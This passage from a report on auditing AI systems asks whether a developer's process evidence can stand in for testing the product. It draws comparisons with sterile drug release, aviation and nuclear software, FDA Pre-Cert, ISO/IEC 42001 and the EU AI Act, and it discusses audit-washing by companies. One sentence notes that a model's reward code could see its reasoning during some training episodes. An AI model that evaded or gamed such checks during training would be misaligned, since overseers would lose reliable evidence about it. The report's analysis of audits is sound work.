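Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and basing the starting figure on the fraction that proved safe after extensive use. For AI developers, this would require a dataset with a grade for each developer's process and a measured failure rate for each of its systems.

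Such a dataset would need to cover many developers, including some with poor processes, because an auditor can't learn how well process quality predicts test results by looking only at good processes. The graders should assess each process without knowing the test results. All the systems should undergo the same tests, and the dataset should include versions that developers decided not to release.

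The failure rates should come from repeated runs, since a single run can make a system look more reliable than it is. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an AI agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions on a single run. Repeated runs suggested that it would pass only six of them more than 90% of the time.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a method from its record, 18 successes in 18 attempts would be enough to justify a 95% probability, before testing, that the next similar system is good. But confirming that all 18 chatbots were good would require testing each one with thousands of questions.

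No such dataset appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies in six areas. One area is governance and accountability. Another, current harms, includes results from several safety benchmarks.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
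| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | F | C- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Converting the grades to the American grade-point scale gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the two columns. This is weak evidence that better-governed companies have safer models. There are only nine companies, and the same experts graded both areas, so their opinion of a company's governance may have influenced its grade for harms. The harms grade also covers privacy, watermarking and military use. Z.ai and Mistral both failed on governance, but Z.ai did much better on harms.

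An auditor could not convert these grades into a starting probability, because a C- does not correspond to a failure rate. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

Other sources cover either test results or developers' processes, but not both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes safety ratings from the AILuminate benchmark. Several leading models rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, and every model did worse under deliberate attack. The report doesn't pair these ratings with grades for the developers' processes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 developers' written safety frameworks on 65 criteria, but it only assumes that a better framework goes with lower risk.

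The process grades also vary with the grader. That evaluation gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The evaluation attributes the difference to its focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks. Two auditors using different scores could therefore start with different probabilities for the same developer, and so run different numbers of tests on the same chatbot.

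## When other industries accept process evidence in place of product tests

AI auditors have no published data on how much a good development process lowers the chance of a bad chatbot. Other industries have had decades to study this question for their own products. Drug regulators let some manufacturers replace a product test with records of the process, while regulators of nuclear plants and medical software have kept their checks on the product.

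### Sterile drugs

Suppose a manufacturer fills 50,000 vials with a drug for injection, seals them, and heats them with steam to kill any microbes. In the traditional final check, a laboratory puts the contents of 20 vials into nutrient broth for two weeks and looks for growth. If 1% of the vials are contaminated, the chance that the sample includes at least one contaminated vial is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Australia's drug regulator, the TGA (2006), gives the same figure and puts the chance at only 63% for a sample of 100. A contaminated vial in the sample can still pass, because some microbes don't grow in the broth.

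Until 1998, European rules made the test even weaker by allowing a second test when the first one found contamination. In the TGA's example, 5% of the items in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests ten. The first test finds contamination about 40% of the time, but both tests find it only 16% of the time, so 84 of 100 such batches pass. An AI developer that reruns a failed evaluation and accepts a pass has the same problem.

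Under *parametric release*, a manufacturer releases a batch without a sterility test if records show that the heating stayed within set limits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted this for steam-sterilized drugs since 1985. The FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) explains that a sterility test typically detects only major errors, whereas process data can show that the chance of a microbe surviving in any one unit is below one in a million.

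The calculation depends on the *D-value*, the time at a given temperature that kills 90% of a particular microbe. If a vial starts with N microbes, the expected number of survivors after t minutes is:

N × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose each vial contains 100 microbes with a D-value of one minute at 121°C. After two minutes, an average of one microbe per vial survives, and after eight minutes the average is one per million vials. An inspector would have to test nearly three million vials, and find them all sterile, to establish that rate by testing, and the tests would use up every vial.

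Engineers don't observe the one-in-a-million rate directly either. They expose large, known numbers of heat-resistant spores to the process, measure how quickly the spores die, and extrapolate. This is reasonable because the measured trend covers many tenfold reductions and the spores are normally harder to kill than the microbes in the product.

The manufacturer also has to measure the conditions inside each load. The FDA's *Parametric Release of Parenteral Drug Products Terminally Sterilized by Moist Heat* (2012) calls for temperature probes accurate to within half a degree, because an error of that size changes the calculated killing effect by about 10%. In the example, a 10% loss would be equivalent to stopping after 7.2 minutes, which would leave about six contaminated vials per million. Real heating cycles include a substantial safety margin.

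The load fails if the manufacturer finds a microbe in the product that is more resistant than the test spores and lacks the data to calculate how well the heat kills it. The load also fails if any critical measurement is outside its limits. In that case, the manufacturer cannot use a passing sterility test to override the failure, a rule that also appears in the European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018).

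Regulators don't accept process evidence for every sterile drug. Heat would damage some drugs, so manufacturers pass them through a fine filter and then fill the vials in a clean room. A microbe from a worker's glove could enter a vial after filtration, and no later step would kill it at a known rate. The European Commission therefore limits parametric release to products sterilized in their final container, and the TGA requires a sterility test for the others. A company that filters its drugs would have to do the test even if it had better-trained staff and more complete records than a company that sterilizes with steam.

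Heating records also support conclusions only about sterility, not about whether each vial contains the right amount of the drug. The European Commission allows manufacturers to replace tests of other properties with process measurements if they have scientific evidence that the measurements are "accurate predictors" of the finished product.

Sadowski and Langille (2022), in *Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products*, use a case of irradiated anthrax spores to illustrate the danger of relying too much on the sterility test. In 2015, the US Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory had been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories for years, believing it was dead. The laboratory had irradiated the spores and then tested a small part of each batch for growth. Investigators criticized the small samples. They also found that the laboratory had not properly established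 how much radiation would kill so many spores, so its irradiation records were no more reliable than its tests.

### Conventional aviation software

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can test flight software for long enough to demonstrate such a rate, so the industry relies heavily on a development standard instead.

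RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-178C in 2011. The rigor the standard requires depends on the worst outcome a software failure could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition must be shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must come out both ways |
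| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | None |

For example, a program might deploy the wing spoilers only if the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. At Level A, the developer needs one test in which both conditions are true, one in which only the first is true and one in which only the second is true. Together, these tests check that the spoilers stay retracted if either condition is false. The developer must also trace every requirement to the code and to the tests that check it.

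DO-178C therefore requires a lot of product testing. Process evidence replaces only a direct measurement of how often the finished software fails. But the standard doesn't specify what failure rate each level achieves, so an engineer can't use "Level A" as a probability in a calculation.

In *Software for Dependable Systems* (Jackson, Thomas and Millett, 2007), a committee of the US National Academies argued that following a particular process is weak evidence that software is dependable. It recommended that developers state exactly which properties the software must have and support each claim with testing and analysis of the software itself. The committee still considered a disciplined process necessary, partly because without one nobody can be sure that the delivered program is the one that was tested.

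The committee discussed a 2001 report by German and Mooney on an analysis of code from already certified aircraft software. The analysis found serious remaining defects and no significant difference between Level A and Level B software. Both levels require a great deal of work, and the study did not compare them with careless development, so it doesn't show that the levels are useless. But it gives auditors no support for assuming that the stricter process produced better code.

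Aviation software has nevertheless had a very good safety record. The standard may explain much of that record, but so may experienced engineers, cautious design, backup systems and decades of accident investigation. An AI developer that copied the paperwork would not gain those other advantages by doing so.

The standard also depends on correct requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Tracing every line of code to those requirements could not have shown that the requirements were dangerous.

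### Learned software in aircraft

DO-178C works poorly for machine learning. Engineers can't trace a requirement to one of a neural network's parameters the way they can trace the spoiler rule to a line of code. The code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, so a handful of inputs may execute every line while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

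EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has responded by developing *learning assurance*. This is a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model will perform well enough on data it has not seen. EASA sets out the approach in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024.

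The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera system that recognizes runways, these might include distances, angles, weather and light. The developer then has to show that the data covers those conditions, keep separate datasets for training and testing, and document how it chose and trained the model. An auditor could check much of this from records.

The developer must also test the trained model on data not used in training, and check that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output. After converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, the developer must test it again, because the conversion can change its behavior. The developer then tests the complete system. Learning assurance adds evidence about data and training without removing the behavioral tests. The 2024 guidance also assumes that the model stops learning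 before approval, so that the version in the aircraft is the one the developer tested.

This approach is easier to apply to a runway detector than to a chatbot. Engineers can list the relevant kinds of weather and measure a runway's position in a photograph, but they would find it much harder to define every condition in which a parent might ask a chatbot about a dose.

As of 2026, the European rules are still being written. According to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness on November 10, 2025. It is meant to implement the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in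 aviation*).

EASA also took comments on a proposed third issue of the concept paper until August 12, 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the agency was still moving toward requirements for particular areas. So there is not yet a long record of approved systems from which to judge how well learning assurance predicts safety in flight.

### Nuclear software in Britain

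Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for two bodies of evidence when the safety of a nuclear plant depends on software. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* call them *production excellence* and *independent confidence-building measures*.

To show production excellence, the supplier has to follow accepted standards for design and coding, run a modern quality management system and test every function of the system. Independent confidence-building requires people outside the supplier's team to examine the finished software, preferably by different methods, and to review the supplier's development process and tests.

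Even if a reactor's shutdown software comes from an excellent supplier with 20 years of clean records, the plant operator must still arrange the independent examination. A clean result does not make up for a poor development process. If the operator finds a specific weakness in how the software was produced, such as missing design reviews, it can propose extra work to address it, but it must justify why that work is enough.

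Before the Sizewell B reactor started up in 1995, outside specialists mathematically analyzed the code of its main computer-based protection system. They also checked that the program stored in the system's memory chips matched the source code. The second check would have caught an error that no review of the source code could reveal, such as one introduced by the compiler.

Statistical testing is another possible independent measure. If a shutdown system must fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, 4,603 representative tests without a failure would support, with 99% confidence, the claim that it meets this target. The regulator can ask for such testing because the target is modest compared with aviation's one in a billion.

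The two requirements don't correspond exactly to process and product, because the supplier's own testing counts toward production excellence. For the health chatbot, the developer's evaluation gate and data reviews would count toward production excellence, and an independent auditor's new dosing questions would count toward confidence-building. An auditor who applied the British rule would still ask some of those questions even if the gate was excellent, although the rule doesn't give a formula for how many.

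### The FDA's attempt to appraise software companies

In 2017, the FDA began a pilot program to test whether it could review medical software faster by evaluating the company that made it. The agency normally reviews many medical devices individually before they go on sale. It thought rules designed for hardware were too slow for software, which developers may update every few weeks.

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes a plan, usually called Pre-Cert, to appraise companies on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that passed could sell lower-risk software without a review of each product, and would get a shorter review for higher-risk software. In return, it would monitor its products in real use and share performance data with the FDA. A merger, a major reorganization or a recurring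 safety problem could trigger a new appraisal.

This was large-scale reliance on process controls, and the plan included a sensible way to check it. FDA staff would assemble mock applications that combined a company appraisal with a shortened product review. They would compare these with the normal applications for the same products to see whether the mock versions gave enough evidence of safety and effectiveness. Every real product still went through the normal review.

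The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) concluded, at the end of a five-year pilot, that the approach was not practical under existing law. The agency had limited the pilot to nine companies because a US law on government paperwork requires special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. It had also formally used the approach in only one approval route, for new kinds of device, so it had few products to study. Any special conditions it set for a participant's product would have applied to similar products from companies it had never appraised. It also could not require participants to provide more information than was already required by law.

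Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had long criticized the FDA's Pre-Cert program, felt vindicated by the agency's report on the pilot. He told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the agency should have known from the start that it lacked the authority. He preferred another FDA idea, under which the agency approves in advance a developer's plan for how learning software may change and how the developer will test each change.

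The FDA also reported problems with the evidence, which bear more directly than the legal problems on whether process evidence can replace product review. It had not fixed the appraisal criteria in advance, so the results were not specific enough to guide its decisions. It collected 250 performance indicators and metrics, such as counts of defects and withdrawn updates, but had trouble turning the information from nine companies into a consistent method. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company had passed its appraisal or with a detailed report, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered.

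The agency found that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. Those reviews were especially valuable for new or higher-risk products. Even for low-risk products, the agency needed to do more work to determine which ones it could safely approve on an appraisal alone. A company might develop excellent software for detecting irregular heartbeats and still have no evidence that its new skin cancer detector works on dark skin.

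Some of the findings favored process evidence. The FDA thought appraisals could supply information that applies to many of a company's products, so reviewers would not have to read the same description of its development methods each time. It also learned more from indicators of how well a company's processes worked than from its written procedures. An AI auditor could likewise ask how many planted errors the pharmacists catch, in addition to checking that a review procedure exists.

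The pilot was based on the premise that rigorous development produces safe and effective software. It included too few companies and products to measure how strongly an appraisal predicts a product's performance.

### Certificates for management systems

Researchers have much more data on management-system certificates. A company gets one when an outside auditor confirms that it has the procedures a standard requires and follows them. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and the newer ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI.

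Simply comparing certified companies with others would be misleading, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates. The better studies follow companies over time and compare them with similar ones.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies certified to ISO 9001 with similar uncertified ones, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The certified companies were much less likely to go out of business afterward. Among the survivors, sales grew about 9% more at certified companies. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. These are signs that the certified companies were better run, though customers may also buy more from a certified supplier whose products are no better. The study did not measure product defects, which would be the closest counterpart to a chatbot giving wrong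 doses.

The evidence on ISO 14001 is less encouraging. In *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, Blackman (2012) studied more than 80,000 Mexican facilities and found that a fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a facility's chance of getting certified over the next three years, so some of the worse performers were seeking certification. Blackman could not detect a large, statistically significant effect of certification on later fines. But fines are an imperfect measure of pollution because inspectors visit some facilities more often than others.

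Planning required by law has shown a clearer effect. Some American states require factories that use toxic chemicals to study their production and write a plan for reducing pollution, but don't require them to carry it out. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. The laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years. Factories report their own releases, so part of the reduction could reflect changes in reporting.

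A 30% reduction would be a good result for a regulator, who cares about the total from thousands of factories, but it would help an auditor of one product much less. Suppose a certificate reliably prevented 30% of serious dosing faults in chatbots. Control risk would then be 70%, and under the audit risk model the auditor would need to ask 2,638 questions instead of 2,995, or 12% fewer. Nobody has shown that any certificate has even this effect on AI systems.

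### What an AI control would have to show

Steam sterilization is the only one of these cases in which regulators let process records fully replace a product test. They can do this because there is a validated link between the process measurement and the product's sterility, not necessarily because manufacturers are more careful than reactor suppliers. Researchers have measured how heat kills microbes, manufacturers measure the heat in each load, and a significant change to the equipment or process requires a new evaluation.

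The table applies this condition to AI controls and other process measurements discussed earlier.

| Process evidence | Property it might predict | State of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fingerprints of two parameter files | Whether the released parameters are the tested ones | Well established |
| Amount of computing power and training data | Average loss on general text | Well measured, but the average can hide dangerous errors |
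| Removal of documents on one subject | Knowledge of that subject | Measured in small models, with results that depend on the question format |
| Ratings of fine-tuning data | Whether a known kind of failure gets worse | Measured, but still with many errors |
| Pharmacists' review of medical data | Rate of wrong doses | No published measurement |
| Minutes and sign-offs | Rate of wrong doses | No published measurement |

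The fingerprint meets the condition, but it can't replace a first test of the model, because a bad model has a fingerprint too. None of the other evidence yet supports skipping a test of the chatbot's doses.

A developer could try to validate the pharmacists' review the way engineers validate a sterilizer. It could plant 200 wrong doses in the data for an experimental model, record how many the pharmacists remove, and check how many of the remaining errors appear in the model's answers. Repeating this with different amounts of review and several random seeds would show whether errors fall predictably as review increases.

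But the developer would struggle to choose the right errors to plant. Engineers can pick spores that survive heat better than the microbes in the product, so those microbes should die at least as fast as the spores. Nobody knows which dosing errors are hardest to keep out of a chatbot. A pharmacist might easily spot the planted errors, while the real errors come from general web text or bad arithmetic, which the review doesn't cover.

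The validation would also expire, because a developer may change the data, the model's size and the training method with every release, whereas a sterilizer can run the same cycle for years. Each change would put the measured link in doubt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

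The filter that looks up every dose in the formulary is the closest thing to a sterilizer in the chatbot example. It acts on the finished answer, as steam acts on the sealed vial, so the source of a wrong dose doesn't matter. But it is a runtime control, and the auditor would still have to test how often it misreads a dose.

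## Process-centered proposals for auditing AI

Nobody has yet validated an AI developer's process the way drug manufacturers validate a sterilizer. Several proposals would nevertheless have auditors spend much of their time examining the developer, and the European Union has written a version of this into law. Under most of these approaches, someone would still test the system, but often not the auditor.

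### Auditing a company against its principles

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) proposes ethics-based auditing as a continuous and constructive process, rather than a single inspection, to help companies put their ethical principles for AI into practice. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured process for assessing an entity's present or past behavior. An organization can use it to validate what it says about its automated decisions.

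In late 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca commissioned an audit that *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* describes as process-oriented. An outside firm compared AstraZeneca's practices with the company's own ethics principles. A clean result would therefore show that the practices matched the principles, but not how often any particular model was wrong.

If the health chatbot's developer had a principle such as "patient safety comes first", an auditor could find out whether the pharmacists have the power to delay a release, but someone would still have to check that the doses the chatbot gives are correct.

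### The three-layer scheme

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett et al., 2023) proposes three kinds of audit, all by independent outsiders. The process-centered one is the *governance audit*, which examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews whether the company's management systems can catch risks specific to language models, and maps who is responsible for what. The auditor also records how the model was developed, including its purpose, design choices, training data and tests.

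The resulting report lists weaknesses in the company's governance and may recommend changes. It is mainly for the company's managers and directors, and auditors usually don't publish such reports.

Mökander and colleagues combine the governance audit with direct testing. In a *model audit*, auditors test the model before anyone builds products on it, measuring, for example, how truthful it is, how it handles unexpected prompts and how easily someone could extract its training data. In an *application audit*, they examine a finished product's purpose and its effects on users, before and after launch. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) presents a later version of the scheme and calls each type of audit "individually necessary".

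The 2023 paper also says governance audits are not enough, because they can directly reduce the risks of malicious use and leaks of sensitive information but only indirectly affect most other risks. It leaves discrimination and misinformation mainly to the other two audits, and a wrong warfarin dose is a kind of misinformation.

The three audits are supposed to inform each other. If a model audit found the model unreliable on children's doses, the application auditor would check whether the chatbot's designers had allowed for this. The governance auditor would check whether the developer has a way to use such findings when building the next model. Process evidence helps in choosing tests and responding to their results, but nothing in the scheme lets an auditor run fewer tests because the governance is good.

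### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, modeled their *criterion audit* on financial auditing. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of criteria derived from a law or standard, and publishes an opinion on each criterion and on the overall outcome.

They applied it to a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. At a minimum, the audit must compare how the tool treats different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the *impact ratio* for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

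Eight of the 14 main criteria concern this comparison, including the choice of data and the definition of a favorable outcome. Three concern governance and require the company to make a person or group accountable for bias, define their duties, and show that they have carried them out. The other three require an assessment of the risks of bias.

Lam and colleagues describe an approach they call *indirect verification*, in which the company tests its own system and submits the results, and the auditor judges whether the company's choices were reasonable. The auditor then checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Their framework also permits *direct assessment*, in which the auditor tests the system. Lam and colleagues think direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification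 may be more efficient for companies with their own internal auditors.

For the chatbot, indirect verification would mean testing the developer's evaluation gate. The auditor would not have to write new questions, but without them the audit would miss whatever the developer's questions miss.

The criterion audit derives from financial auditing but has no counterpart to controls reliance. A system has to meet all the criteria, so excellent governance does not reduce the required bias analysis. The audit's risk assessment can improve that analysis, though. For example, if a company reports that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of the tool's results, the auditor reviewing the statistics can check whether the company's measure of selection accounts for page position.

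A completed audit is also weak evidence that a tool is fair. None of the 14 main criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, and the law does not require a tool to pass the audit. An employer could therefore comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.4, as long as the audit was less than a year old and a summary of the results was public.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied a certifier that its AI *management system* meets the standard. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a certifier's guide, presents this as a way to strengthen the governance of processes for developing and using AI. The standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and a company declares which of them apply to it, according to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*

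The certificate does not attest to how any model behaves. CyberSaint, a software vendor, says the standard covers the management of AI, "not the safety of any individual model". BSI, another certifier, says certification does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

A reader should also check which part of the company the certificate covers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the certified organization can be a single department. The chatbot company's certificate could cover its research department but not the team running the live product.

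*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products. Anthropic obtained its certificate before it released Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose reward code had access to its reasoning in some training episodes. The certifier may still have done its job well, because a certifier could find every required procedure in place without ever looking at the inputs to the reward code.

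### The two routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to show that a *high-risk* AI system meets the law's requirements before they sell it or put it into use. The act sets out two procedures of its own for this.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* gives the text of the first, called *internal control*. The company itself checks its quality management system against the law, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and confirms that the development process and the monitoring after launch match the documentation. No outsider is involved, so this is not an independent audit.

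In the second procedure, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a *notified body* (an outside assessor that a national authority has appointed) assesses both the quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant to its work, it gets full access to the data the company used for training and testing.

The notified body may ask the company for more evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It may also test certified systems during its periodic audits of the quality management system. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways to verify compliance have proved insufficient.

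A notified body that is satisfied with the company's tests can therefore issue a certificate without running any of its own. Of these proposals, this comes closest to controls reliance, and it permits more reliance than the PCAOB does, which always requires some substantive work on significant accounts. The annex doesn't specify how many tests are adequate or how confident the notified body must be.

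Few companies will have to use this procedure. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is meant for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Developers of these systems may still choose internal control if they fully apply harmonized standards or common specifications. Developers of high-risk systems for areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement must use internal control.

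If a product already needs an outside safety assessment, the developer of AI in that product follows the product's existing procedure. If the health chatbot counted as a medical device that needs such an assessment, its developer would use the medical device procedure, and the assessor would also consider the AI Act's requirements.

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)), and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (according to the industry federation FEDIL). The amending law, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the need for changes partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems. Data on how often notified bodies decide to run their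 own tests will therefore not be available for some time.

| Proposal | What the auditor examines | What a clean result means | Who tests the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based audit, as at AstraZeneca | Company practices | They match the company's principles | Not settled by the audit of practices |
| Governance audit in the three-layer scheme | Management, responsibilities and development records | The developer's governance is adequate | Other auditors, in the model and application audits |
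| Criterion audit with indirect verification | The company's tests, governance and risk assessment | The system meets the published criteria | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The AI management system | It meets the standard | Outside the certificate's claim |
| AI Act, Annex VI | No outside auditor | The company declares that it complies | The company |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Quality management system and technical documentation | Both meet the law's requirements | The company, and the notified body if it isn't satisfied |

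### Future versions

A behavioral test covers only the version tested, which the developer may replace a month later. An audit of the developer's process could remain useful for longer. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue that examining only the product is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or is a black box. Such a system may change or behave unexpectedly after the inspection, so the assessor also needs to know how the company would respond.

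This is a good reason to examine the company, but a company that responds well to surprises can still release a bad version. The 100 copies of BERT came from the same process, and some failed badly where others did fairly well. Annex VII supplements approval of the process by requiring the company to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment.

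Jacobs and colleagues want assessors to examine both the company and the system. They criticized the European Commission's draft of the 2026 amendments because, in their reading, it would have let some products pass on the basis of quality assurance alone, without requiring a test or inspection of the AI system.

### Access to secrets

Developers may prefer to show an auditor their procedures rather than hand over a valuable model. Annex VII accommodates this preference by allowing access to the model only as a last resort and protecting trade secrets even then.

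A thorough process audit can require more access than a behavioral test. Mökander and colleagues propose three types of audit, of which governance audits need the most access, including to facilities, staff, internal documents and training data. They want governance auditors to see safeguards for high-risk projects that the company may not want to discuss publicly. Application audits often need only access to the product and public information about it.

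The chatbot's auditor could ask 3,000 dosing questions through an ordinary account without seeing any confidential files, but would need the training data to find out whether the pharmacists' review worked. A process audit protects secrets better than direct testing only if it stays fairly superficial, for example by confirming that a review procedure exists.

### Prevention at the source

Some problems are easier to prevent during development than to find in a finished model. Mökander and colleagues give the example of training techniques that make a model less likely to reveal personal data. An auditor who reviews the choice of technique could get the developer to change it before an expensive training run.

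Bodkin and colleagues make a newer version of this argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the researchers worry that staff no longer understand what they approve. A flaw in that code can affect a trained model, where it may be undetectable and fixing it requires retraining.

One proposal is *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. If they don't understand the work well enough, they have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they do. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

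Comprehension audits require staff to thoroughly understand the design and how the code works, but not to explain the root causes of the model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. This limit matters for controls reliance because the engineers could pass the audit without being able to predict the chatbot's answer about potassium. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as an addition to safety assessments of the models, and they have not yet shown that the audits reduce failures.

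Prevention also depends on someone knowing what to prevent. Mökander and colleagues cite a study that found commercial systems for classifying gender in photos were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their systems after the study came out, which Mökander and colleagues take as a sign of inadequate risk management. They may well be right, but the study's researchers discovered the problem by testing the systems.

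### Harms without a settled measure

People disagree about what counts as toxic language or unfair treatment, so an auditor may not know what to measure. For example, if 60% of the applicants in one group are qualified for a job and 40% in another, no hiring tool can select exactly the qualified applicants and also select both groups at the same rate.

In such cases, an auditor can at least check whether the company chose its definition openly and for good reasons. Auditors do this in the criterion audit when they ask a company to justify its choice of favorable outcome, such as being interviewed or being hired.

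Justifying a definition doesn't show that the tool satisfies it. Once the company has chosen equal selection rates, for example, an auditor can measure whether the tool produces them. If nobody can agree on any measure of a harm, it is also hard to show that the company's process reduces it. The argument doesn't apply to harms that are easy to define, such as an excessive dose.

### Checking systems of control

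Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a more general danger in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). Checking a large organization's work directly is expensive, so auditors increasingly check its systems of control instead. Organizations then build systems that are easy to audit. An auditor may confirm that a hospital has a procedure for improving care without learning whether its patients are better off.

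Power described a tendency but did not measure how common it is. Financial auditing rules provide some protection against it by requiring some substantive procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no equivalent requirement to test a model's behavior. Under Annex VII, the protection depends on how easily the notified body is satisfied.

Lam and colleagues take up a related idea of Power's, the "regress of mistrust". If outsiders can't see how an audit was done, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then someone has to audit the auditor. The criterion audit requires publishing the criteria and results, which partly remedies this. If they are detailed enough, readers of the chatbot's audit can see that nobody tested children's doses.

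### Audit-washing

A company engages in *audit-washing* when it uses an inadequate audit to make a harmful or illegal practice look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example from privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to get an outside assessment of their privacy programs. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping laws.

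These assessors compared each company against its own goals, not an outside standard. An ethics-based audit against a company's own principles has the same weakness, because a company can satisfy vague or undemanding principles without doing much to make its AI safer.

Companies can also look for a lenient auditor, a practice accountants call *opinion shopping*. Lam and colleagues warn that almost nothing prevents this in AI auditing, and that auditors have a business reason to make their audits easy to pass. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, so they know the market firsthand.

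A critical audit may not change much. In 2020, independent auditors of civil rights at Facebook published a harsh 89-page report. The company had no obligation to follow their recommendations, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change they asked for.

Behavioral tests can also be used for audit-washing. The chatbot's developer could hire a lenient tester who asks only about adult doses of common drugs, and then advertise a perfect score. But if the questions and answers were published, another pharmacist could at least see what was missing and ask about a toddler's dose.

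## Outcome-centered proposals for auditing AI

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot by questioning it, without the developer's permission. Outcome-centered auditing grew out of tests like this, which researchers used to find discrimination by people long before they tried them on software.

### Testing for discrimination from outside

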